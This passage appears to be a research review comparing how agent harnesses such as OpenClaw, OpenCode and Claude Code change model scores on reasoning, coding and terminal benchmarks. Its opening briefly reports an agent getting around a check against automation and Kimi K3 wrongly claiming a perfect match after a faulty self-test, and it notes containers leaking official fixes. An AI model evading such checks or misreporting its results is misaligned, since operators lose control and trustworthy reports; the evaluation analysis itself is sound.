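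openJiuwen did better by the benchmark's rule. Many companies would prefer the other two results, because an agent that gets around a check against automation may be doing something its operator has forbidden. The message to continue appeared in nine of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks, and this was the only one of those nine where it led to a different result from both other harnesses.

openJiuwen also asks the model to check every requirement before it finishes. Kimi K3 received this request on 54 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, yet it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that the team read. One task was to build a simulated game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. Kimi spent seven more turns checking its work with a faulty test of its own and again reported a perfect match. The scorer found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. A request to check again is not much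 use if the model repeats the same bad check.

### The adapter between harness and benchmark

OpenClaw's developers built it as a personal assistant, so it has no standard way to submit a software repair. An evaluator has to write an adapter that starts the harness in the task's container, passes on the instructions and collects the result. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks. Averaged over three runs, OpenClaw scored 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for the same comparison.

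With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable, and the scorer could not apply the model's patch on 69.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the evaluation framework produced the patch by comparing the edited files with the originals. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

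Among the hand-written patches that applied, about 62% solved the task (19.3 / 30.9). Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from formatting problems. The rest is harder to explain, partly because the tasks with patches that applied may have been easier than average.

An adapter also has to prepare the container properly. Zheng and colleagues found that many containers still held the project's later history, including the official fix, which an agent could look up. After they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5. They ran each model only once before and once after the change, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but none of the eight models scored higher afterwards.

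A small oversight in setup can put one harness at a disadvantage. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails in a container without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks and about 2 points lower on the larger set. The 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks and could be chance, but an evaluator who missed the failed download would have attributed any loss to OpenCode's design.

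### Models trained in one harness

Developers often train models for agent work on trajectories of successful attempts, each produced with a particular harness. The model can learn that harness's tool names, formats and conventions along with the skill.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) compares a model trained on 8,000 trajectories from Claude Code with one trained on 8,000 from OpenClaw. When both ran in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the model trained on Claude Code trajectories scored 24.2 and the other scored 16.1. When both ran in OpenClaw on WildClawBench, the model trained on OpenClaw trajectories led by 6.2 points. It also led by 2.7 points on a third benchmark, in a harness that neither model had trained in.

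This is what we would expect if models learn the conventions of a particular harness. But each benchmark was run in only one harness, so the tasks changed along with the harness. Training on OpenClaw trajectories might prepare a model better for WildClawBench's tasks in any harness. Running both models in both harnesses on the same benchmark would separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks.

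Open models are especially exposed to this problem. According to *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026), the trajectories used to fine-tune them come almost entirely from OpenHands. Models fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories lose up to 29 points when they move to another, a figure Liu and Han cite from this paper. The base models vary far less. Comparing harnesses with a fine-tuned model therefore partly measures how closely each harness resembles the one used in training.

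Thangarajah argues that planning is an important part of what fails to carry over between harnesses. Some of it is a plan the agent writes before it starts, and some is in the conventions that structure its work as it proceeds. DCAS redirects a harness's model calls so that any model can run in any command-line harness without changes to the harness. In an experiment that varied the source of the plan, better plans improved results by more than changing harness reduced them. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of trajectories that included planning, all from one harness, also improved it in other harnesses. A model's dependence on a harness therefore results at least partly from how developers choose the training data.

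Training can also help more in some harnesses than in others. *Finding the Right Fit* cites results from Polar, a system for training agents inside existing harnesses. One model's gains ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, to 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. A plausible reason is that the model already worked well in Qwen Code and had much more room to improve in Codex.

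General-purpose models from large developers may depend less on a particular harness. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, and it passed 21 in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, the developer's harness could still have a modest advantage, but a loss of 29 percentage points would have meant passing 13 fewer tasks.

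## Do harnesses help open models answer hard reasoning questions?

A model needs a harness to repair software but can answer a mathematics question without one, so researchers can use reasoning questions to compare the same model with and without a harness. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with AlphaDiana and found no consistent benefit from harnesses. Other studies found large gains from tools on some questions, and the differences between the studies help explain when a harness is worth using.

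### How the comparison worked

Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6, three models with downloadable weights. They ran each model in the OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode harnesses, and in Direct mode, without tools. The questions came from AIME 26, IMO-AnswerBench, GPQA-Diamond, HLE-Verifiable and MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro is a set of 1,730 university-level questions with images.

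Qwen and Gemma also attempted two sets of interactive tasks: 50 repairs from SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. Direct mode can't do these, so the baselines were SWE-agent for the repairs and terminus-2 for the terminal tasks.

Within each comparison, the team used the same model, questions, scorer and sampling settings. Every system could generate up to 131,072 tokens per response. The harnesses ran with their own prompts and tools in the default configurations an ordinary user would get. Nobody had adapted them to exam questions.

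The total amount of work was not equal across setups. A harness can call the model many times, so a harness run could generate far more text than a Direct run. ZeroClaw also stopped after 100 rounds of tool use, a limit the other harnesses didn't have.

All systems had a time limit of 9,300 seconds, just over two and a half hours. To check whether this limit affected the results, the team rescored the attempts under shorter limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, some shorter limit would have preserved at least 99% of the accuracy, so extra time would probably not have helped. The exception was Qwen in OpenCode on GPQA-Diamond, which was still producing correct answers close to the limit, so its score there may be slightly too low.

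Each system attempted every AIME problem four times but every other question only once. The team didn't rerun any agent on the other question sets under the same conditions, so there is no direct measure of how much those scores would vary by chance.

### Scores with and without a harness

All three harnesses lowered Qwen's score on all five benchmarks. If harnesses made no difference, Direct would have a one-in-four chance of being the best of the four systems on any one benchmark, and about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the best on all five. The chance that at least one of three models would show this pattern is still only about 1 in 340. So even without a rerun, the harnesses, taken together, almost certainly made Qwen worse at these questions, though this doesn't tell us which individual differences were real.

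ZeroClaw's gains for Gemma on all five sets are weaker evidence than they seem. A harness that made no difference would beat Direct mode on all five sets about once in 32 tries. The study tested nine pairs of model and harness, so even if no harness made a difference, roughly a quarter of studies like this one would have at least one pair with gains on all five sets. Gemma also did worse with at least one other harness, OpenCode. On 587 questions from HLE-Verifiable, it got 164 right in Direct mode and 140 in OpenCode, a loss of 4 percentage points.

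For Kimi, the direction depended on the questions. OpenClaw raised its score on HLE-Verifiable and lowered it on GPQA-Diamond.

On the interactive tasks, none of the three harnesses beat the baseline, terminus-2, with either model. Qwen solved 35 of the 89 terminal tasks in terminus-2, 26 in OpenClaw, and 13 each in ZeroClaw and OpenCode. On the 88 tasks with results for both terminus-2 and OpenClaw, Qwen solved seven only in OpenClaw and 16 only in terminus-2. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. Gemma also did clearly worse in ZeroClaw than in terminus-2 (p = 0.001), and probably worse in OpenCode (p = 0.021). Its lower score in OpenClaw could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

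These results are weaker evidence about harness design than the results on question sets. The Terminal-Bench team wrote terminus-2 for this kind of task, while the other harnesses needed adapters. Connecting OpenClaw to the benchmark took about 3,000 lines of new code. Zheng and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw showed that an agent can lose most of its score because of a poor adapter, so part of the 22-task gap between terminus-2 and OpenCode may come from OpenCode's adapter rather than OpenCode itself.

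### Gains and losses on GPQA-Diamond

The difference between two scores doesn't show how many questions changed in each direction. Zhou and colleagues counted these changes for Qwen on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. In the table, a gain is a question that Direct missed and the harness got right, and a loss is the reverse.

| System | Gains | Losses | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
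| Direct | – | – | 159 | 80.3% |
| OpenClaw | 8 | 36 | 131 | 66.2% |
| OpenCode | 10 | 24 | 145 | 73.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 13 | 18 | 154 | 77.8% |

Each harness's result is Direct's 159 plus the gains minus the losses. For OpenClaw, that is 159 + 8 − 36 = 131.

OpenClaw clearly hurt Qwen on this benchmark and OpenCode probably did, but ZeroClaw may have made no difference. If a harness had no effect, a question whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as OpenClaw's would then occur about three times in 100,000, one at least as uneven as OpenCode's about once in 40, and one at least as uneven as ZeroClaw's nearly half the time.

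Zhou and colleagues conclude that harnesses can solve new questions even as they lower overall accuracy. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are weak evidence for this, because every question has four options, so blind guessing on the 39 questions that Direct missed would get about 10 right. The harnesses got 8, 10 and 13 of them right. Some of these gains may still reflect better reasoning, since a model that is confidently wrong about a question does worse than blind guessing, but the counts alone can't show whether they do.

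The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many answers would change in a rerun of Direct. Suppose Qwen either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four options. To get 39 wrong, it would have guessed on about 52 questions and got about 13 of them right. In a rerun, about 10 of those right answers would become wrong, and about 10 of the wrong answers would become right. If Qwen could always narrow its guesses to two options, about 20 answers would change in each direction. ZeroClaw's 18 losses fall within this range of 10 to 20, OpenCode's 24 are not far above it, and OpenClaw's 36 are well above it.

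Some losses may have little to do with reasoning, because the count includes attempts that failed for technical reasons. OpenClaw's unsuccessful attempts were on average about twelve times as long as its successful ones, while Direct's were about twice as long. This suggests that in some of OpenClaw's failed attempts the model kept working without reaching an answer. Formatting is a less likely cause, since Qwen's scores on this benchmark stayed the same under the stricter answer extractor.

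### Why no agent scores 175

For 175 of the 198 questions (88.4%), at least one of the four systems answered correctly. That is 16 more than Direct solved, but no single agent scored that high. As with Pass@k, one correct answer is enough for a question to count, and picking out that answer requires the answer key.

Such a total also rises with extra guesses. If three more systems guessed blindly on the 39 questions that Direct missed, at least one of them would be right on about 23, whereas the three harnesses together added 16. The total also doesn't fall when a harness misses questions that Direct solved, so a harness that missed all of them would still raise it with a few lucky answers. It would be fairer to compare the 175 with the number of questions that Direct solves at least once in four attempts, which Zhou and colleagues didn't measure on this benchmark.

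*ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to use this potential, which is to combine answers. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger relative of the Qwen model in AlphaDiana, answered each question about images once without tools and once with web search, a page reader and Python. It then read both attempts and produced a combined answer.

On MSEarth-MCQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in Earth science, the model scored 65.5% without tools and 68.4% with them. It answered about 7.5% of the questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them, so always picking the correct attempt when there was one would have scored about 76%. Combining the two answers scored 69.4%, one point above tools alone. About half of that gain came from having a second attempt, since combining two attempts with tools scored 68.9%. With Kimi-K2.5, combining an attempt with tools and one without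 beat the best pair of attempts with the same method by 1.9 points.

Combining the two attempts works much better on some sets of questions than on others. On VisualSimpleQA, which asks for facts about things shown in images, it raised the score from 65.6% with tools to 80.0%. Always choosing the better of the two attempts would have scored only about 75%, so the model must have used parts of both to find some new answers. On CSVQA, a set of Chinese science questions, the combined answers scored slightly below both original methods.

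### Removing tools, adding skills and keeping memory

Zhou and colleagues also tested which parts of a harness matter. They ran Qwen and Kimi in OpenCode and ZeroClaw on AIME 26 and GPQA-Diamond, first in the default configuration and then without the tool descriptions and related instructions. Without them, average accuracy rose in three of the four tests with OpenCode and fell in three of the four with ZeroClaw.

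The clearest result was for Kimi in OpenCode on AIME 26, with four attempts at each of 30 problems.

| | Correct attempts | Avg@4 | Problems solved at least once | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 104 of 120 | 86.7% | 30 | 100% |
| Without tools | 116 of 120 | 96.7% | 29 | 96.7% |

Without tools, the agent solved 29 of the 30 problems on all four attempts and never solved the other one. With tools, it solved every problem at least once but failed 16 attempts in total. At most three of those failures were on the problem it never solved without tools, so at least 13 were on problems it always solved without them. That would be very unlikely if the tools made no difference.

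The drop in Pass@4 comes from a single problem, so it is much weaker evidence. An agent that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all four attempts about 32% of the time by chance.

The experiment doesn't show that the tools themselves were the cause, because removing them also shortened the prompt. OpenCode's prompt normally describes tools for the command line, files, web pages and task lists, and ZeroClaw's includes tools for scheduling and the weather. These descriptions may distract a model from a mathematics problem even if it never calls a tool.

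*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. It tested models on questions they could answer without a tool, then gave them access to one. Adding a one-sentence instruction about what the tool was for raised the share of questions they answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but also made them use the tool less when they needed it. A better prompt might therefore recover some of the accuracy lost with a harness, without removing its tools.

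The results were less encouraging for skills, which are sets of written instructions that the model can open when it needs them. Zhou and colleagues tried two libraries of skills with the same models, harnesses and benchmarks. Average accuracy rose in only two of the 16 comparisons, both with Qwen.

One skill library covered documents, interface design and web development, so there was little reason to expect it to help with physics. The other was a fairer test because it contained a seven-step procedure for quantitative problems and notes on the main areas of mathematics. Kimi in ZeroClaw opened this library's main file on every attempt at GPQA-Diamond, yet its accuracy fell. The model probably already knew how to approach such questions and gained nothing from a general procedure. Skills might help more when they contain facts the model lacks, such as how a particular laboratory runs its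 equipment.

For the experiments with memory, the team used only Qwen on AIME 26. By default, the harnesses cleared their memory after every attempt. The team added an instruction to use memory and tried three ways of keeping it:

- The agent kept notes from its earlier attempts at the same problem.
- It kept notes from all earlier problems in the run.
- It used a fixed set of notes from the previous year's competition, AIME 25.

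Memory helped OpenCode and hurt OpenClaw and ZeroClaw in all three settings. All nine combinations scored below Qwen's 89.2% (107 of 120 attempts) in Direct mode, so even the best one did not recover the accuracy lost by using a harness.

OpenCode puts earlier solutions into the prompt, while the other two harnesses store summaries and search them. Full solutions may be more useful than summaries, but this experiment can't isolate that effect because the harnesses differ in too many other ways. Accuracy levelled off or fell over the later attempts, even though notes from the same problem should have been the most helpful, possibly because a wrong solution in memory leads the model to repeat the mistake.

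### When tools do help

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a much more favourable result with a simpler setup in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave seven models an isolated computer with internet access and three tools: a command line, a file editor and a command to finish. The table compares each model's scores without and with the computer.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
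|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 83.3 → 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 81.1 → 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 76.7 → 77.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 54.0 → 68.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 74.4 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 48.7 → 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 56.4 → 49.3 |

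Scores rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and both declines were for the smallest model. The gains for strong models were less consistent across subjects than Cheng and colleagues describe. In biomedicine, GPT-5 lost 6.8 points and Kimi-K2 lost 5.0. MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points on a test of following instructions.

The prompt is a plausible reason why this setup helped when AlphaDiana's harnesses so often hurt. Cheng and colleagues told the models to calculate with programs and to put only the final answer in a file. OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode used prompts for general assistance or coding, with many more tools. Internet access could also raise scores if models looked up the answers, but Cheng and colleagues rewrote the problems to make this harder and checked a sample of trajectories. The models and questions also differed. Running Qwen3.5-27B in the simple setup on AlphaDiana's questions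 would show how much harness design matters.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) measured how tools changed the accuracy of three small open models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rose by 4.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, and rose by 10.5 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Cheng and colleagues also found that a general Qwen model got worse at mathematics while the coding model improved greatly. A model trained to write programs is likely to make better use of a computer. Qwen3-Coder also had more room to improve, since it started from 26% in Cheng and colleagues' test.

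Newer models may handle tools better than the ones in AlphaDiana. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) already tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B in August. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Kimi K3 solved 90% of its coding runs, compared with 92% for the best closed models. These are coding results, so they don't show that a harness now helps these models with science questions. Newer models can also answer more questions without help, which leaves less for a harness to add.

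How much tools help depends at least as much on the type of question as on the model. *MathConstraint* (2026) uses combinatorial problems, in which the solver must find an arrangement that meets a list of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5% of them without tools and 70.5% with Python. Most of its programs tried one possibility after another, which a computer does far faster than a model can in writing. AIME competition problems, by contrast, are meant to be solved with pencil and paper, so they rarely require a long search. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that tools helped only slightly or lowered performance on its mathematical tasks.

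*DAR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared open Qwen models in several harnesses on questions about applying rules. Claude Code gave the highest accuracy on a set of tax calculations for three of the four Qwen models tested in it, but had no consistent advantage on tasks that only required sorting cases into categories. Asking the model directly remained a strong alternative, and Claude Code did not always beat it for the weaker models.

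Tools also help when the model lacks a fact. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, search and Python raised the average score on all six sets of image questions. The gain was about 10 points on VisualSimpleQA, at most 3 points on four of the others, and almost nothing on WorldVQA, another test of factual knowledge. With tools, the answers to about 12% of all 11,572 questions changed from wrong to right, and 9.7% changed from right to wrong. The tools did not cause all of these changes, because some would have occurred in a rerun.

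Tools also shortened the model's reasoning between actions by 60–90%. Pan and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on search results instead of looking carefully at the image. They therefore gave it an optional action that sends the image and the history to the same model, without tools, for a fresh analysis. This raised scores by 1.3 to 7.5 points over ordinary tool use.

On VisualSimpleQA, most of the improvement remained when the action returned only a placeholder instead of a fresh analysis. The placeholder version gained 5.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the full version. To use the action, the model had to write down what it knew and what it was unsure about, which may have helped by itself. On WorldVQA, the placeholder version gained only 1.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the full version, so most of the improvement there came from the fresh analysis.

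Tools can raise a model's score while making its reasoning worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found that a code interpreter increased final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points. But when they compared the reasoning, models without the interpreter won more often. Models with it made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors or unjustified assumptions. A program may find the right number by checking many cases without showing why no other number could work. A scorer that compares only final answers would give this full marks, even though it doesn't provide the proof a student or mathematician might need.

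## How far do scores move between harnesses on coding and terminal tasks?

Coding and terminal tasks have no Direct mode as a baseline, so researchers compare one harness with another. In most 2026 studies, a model's score moves by less than 10 points between finished harnesses. Strong and weak models differ by much more than that, but the leading models often differ by less. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the harness or the model matters more, depending on which models and harnesses they compare.

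### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang and colleagues make the case for the harness. According to their "binding constraint thesis", the scores of similarly able models on long tasks often vary as much between harnesses as between models, or more. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the thesis compares two variances:

HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, for one model

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models, in one harness

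The test covered three models in three harnesses written for the experiment, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each model-harness pair. The minimal harness sends the model its whole history and raw error messages, and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary faults. The full one also checks the work at every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

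The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the variances are in squared points.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| HV | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, for example, and its three scores lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that. The average of the squared distances is 29.56. The average of the three HV values is 18.48 and the average of the three MV values is 2.37, so

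18.48 / 2.37 = 7.8

This ratio compares squared distances. In points, the typical spread was about 4.3 across harnesses and about 1.5 across models, a ratio of 2.8.

Zhang and colleagues also split the total variance of the nine scores into three parts. Differences between the models' averages account for 0.6 squared points, differences between the harnesses' averages for 16.7, and the interaction, which is large when a harness helps some models more than others, for 1.8. Most of the variation therefore comes from an improvement between the minimal harness and the full one that every model shared.

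The order of the models changed between harnesses. Across the nine comparisons of two models in two harnesses, the leader changed six times. This is weak evidence for an interaction between model and harness, because we would expect about four or five changes if the three models were equally good and chance decided every order. Three of the six changes also depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

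### Larger gaps on public leaderboards

The biggest harness gaps in the debate come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks for a total of 21,730 attempts. Earlier results had been hard to compare because only two of those benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, the study ran models in both SWE-agent and a generalist harness that it also used for other benchmarks.

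Zhang and colleagues quote the leaderboard's scores for this subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 percentage points apart.

These gaps show how much a model can lose without an interface designed for repairing code. Sonnet and GPT-5 both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either harness. The gaps therefore don't show that the choice of harness changes which model scores higher.

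On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a harness shared with other models and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the top six models in the shared harness, although the top six were bound to have similar scores.

On Terminal-Bench 2, an automated search for better harness code raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Leaderboards that list one model under several harnesses often show gaps this large, but the gaps can't be attributed to the harnesses alone, because different teams built them with different budgets, and some may have tuned theirs on the benchmark's own tasks or submitted only their best run. These listings also don't show which part of a harness made the difference, or whether it would help another model. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain tuned around one model and that scored lower with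 another.

### Ten models in seven harnesses

A controlled comparison of public harnesses avoids most of these problems. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, including software engineering and business operations. Scripts checked the final files and gave partial credit for each finished part.

GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, a gap of 13.5 points, or 37 tasks. With partial credit, its average scores were only 1.8 points apart. In Codex, it evidently got most of the way through many tasks without finishing them, so the choice of harness matters more to users who can't accept unfinished work.

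In the full results, scores varied more between models than between harnesses. On average score, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 7 points, while the median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 12.6. For full credit, these gaps were 7.9 and 11.0. Yao and colleagues made only one attempt per combination, so chance accounts for part of every gap.

Qwen3.8-27B was far more sensitive to the choice of harness than the other models, scoring 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose, an open-source harness, has no separate tool for reading text files. Qwen kept trying to call a "read" tool anyway, while other models used the command line. A mismatch like this can greatly lower a score, but a developer could probably fix it in an afternoon.

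Yao and colleagues also tested how much a user would gain by matching the harness to the model. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then measured performance on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points and barely changed the average score. These results are a better guide to the practical benefit than the 13.5-point gap, which compares the best of seven harnesses with the worst after the results are known.

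### Evidence that the model matters more

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), consists of long professional tasks from 55 fields. Many of the tasks need graphical software as well as a command line. GPT-5.5 was run in five harnesses and fully solved between 19.1% of tasks (in Droid) and 24.0% (in Codex), a span of 4.9 points. When 14 models were run in OpenClaw, the share of tasks fully solved ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a span of 16.8 points.

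The span across models is 3.4 times the span across harnesses, but 14 scores usually spread further than five. If scores follow a normal distribution, correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 2.3. The ratio also depends on the choice of GPT-5.5 for the harness comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 ranged from 13.2% in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, to 20.4% in Cursor.

The gap was much larger for GPT-5.4, an older model in the same results, which solved 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw and only 7.2% in Codex. Someone who used only Codex would therefore see GPT-5.5 as a huge advance on GPT-5.4, with a gain of 16.8 points, but the gain in OpenClaw was 0.6 points. A technical fault could explain part of the gap, because GPT-5.4 averaged exactly zero in Codex on the 38 hardest tasks, even with partial credit, compared with 7.3 in OpenClaw.

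*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. Liu and Han's main finding was that switching harnesses changes about as many results as a rerun does. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it solved 19 in one harness and 20 in each of the other two.

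The harness study on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro is much larger, with 642 tasks in each cell. Dan and colleagues report these percentages of tasks solved:

| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

In the same study, the task explains 31.7% of the variance in individual results (solved or failed), the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29%, and the interaction of model and harness 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation from run to run on particular tasks.

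GLM-5.3's score moved by 13.5 points in Harness-Bench but by only 0.9 here. One reason is that the model already solves 96% of the tasks here, which leaves almost no room for a better harness to raise its score. Inkling's two scores, the lower ones in the table, suggest that the harness can still matter when a model has more room to improve.

### Why the answers differ

#### A bare harness or a finished product

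Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the usual safeguards out of their minimal harness. In their logs, the model often found a plausible repair under this harness, then ran out of its 50 steps or broke something else. They also limited each response to 4,096 tokens in all three harnesses, which may have hurt most in the minimal one because it allowed only one malformed reply.

Without the minimal harness, the ratio of harness variance to model variance falls from 7.8 to 3.3. The drop is large because every model scored lowest with that harness. A simple harness can still score well. In Dan and colleagues' study, mini-SWE-agent came within 2 points of the best harness for all three models.

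#### Models that were chosen for similar scores

Even with only the two better harnesses, scores vary more between harnesses than between models, and the choice of models explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored 44.6, 45.3 and 45.4 on a public coding leaderboard. This follows from their thesis about comparable models, but it also guarantees that scores vary little between models.

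If Kimi K2.6 had scored 10 points lower in every harness, the average model variance would be 30.9 instead of 2.37. The harness variance would stay at 18.48, since subtracting the same number from all of a model's scores doesn't change their spread. The ratio of harness variance to model variance would therefore fall from 7.8 to 0.6, reversing the conclusion that scores vary more between harnesses than between models.

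Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with real scores in *ShellBench*. They tested 18 models in all five of their harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model-harness pair attempted each task nine times. The table gives the median spread in points.

| | Across models, in one harness | Across harnesses, for one model |
|---|---|---|
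| All 18 models | 47.9 | 8.3 |
| Five best models | 7.9 | 9.6 |

The effect of the harness hardly changes between the rows, but the effect of the model shrinks to a sixth because the second row leaves out every model that did badly. The model therefore matters more than the harness when choosing between a leading model and a cheap one, while the two matter about equally when choosing among the five best.

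The 100 tasks aren't coding tasks, and a model graded 90 of them. The model agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of the individual criteria they checked. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, but it came third of the five harnesses on average.

#### General and task-specific harnesses

The gaps of 34 points and more on SWE-bench Verified Mini came from comparing a repair tool with a generalist. We would expect the smaller gaps in Agents' Last Exam, since most of its harnesses are general products with similar parts and Sun and colleagues gave them all the same tools for controlling a desktop.

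*Does the Harness Matter?*, a post about that benchmark, suggests why harness gains on Terminal-Bench may not carry over. Terminal tasks resemble each other, so a developer can tailor a harness closely to them, whereas tasks from dozens of professions have less in common. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so comparing the score gaps between harnesses on each can't isolate the effect of specialisation.

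#### Averages and single attempts

The "7.8 times" and the "0.3%" also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compare average scores. Dan and colleagues divide up the variance of single pass-or-fail attempts, which is large regardless of the harness.

If two harnesses solve 55% and 65% of the same tasks, each score is 5 points from the average of 60%, so the variance between the harnesses is 25 squared points. Individual pass-or-fail results have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 2,400 squared points. The harness therefore explains about 1% of the variance (25 / 2,400), but the 10-point difference in scores is still large enough to matter.

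Both measures can be worked out for both studies from their published scores:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average harness variance (squared points) | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Average model variance (squared points) | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Harness variance / model variance | 7.8 | 0.22 |
| Harness's share of single results | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Model's share of single results | 0.02% | 2.7% |

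The harness explains less than 1% of single results in both studies, including the one that argues for its importance, so the 0.3% is not evidence that harnesses are unimportant. But on the same measure, the ratio is still 7.8 in one study and 0.22 in the other, a difference that must come from the models, harnesses and tasks. Removing Inkling alone brings both average variances in Dan and colleagues' study below 1 squared point and changes the ratio to 0.8.

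### Does the effect depend on the model?

A better harness doesn't seem to help every model equally, but the differences don't follow a simple pattern.

In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). Stronger models may be better at working around awkward tools. But the full-credit rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, still varied by 9 points. In ShellBench, the five best models were no less sensitive to the harness than the rest.

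The model's developer also seems to matter. All five OpenAI models in ShellBench got their lowest score in Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic. If the harness made no difference, the chance that all five would do worst in the same one is about 1 in 600. Claude Code isn't a poor harness in general, since it gave the highest solve rate for every model in the harness comparison in *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program the rules of video games.

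In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested directly how far scores move between harnesses, and published the predictions before collecting the data. GAIA asks general questions that need web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, so the results may not hold for coding. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts planned for each. The first harness was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the third, the same model took the separate roles of planner, actor and rater.

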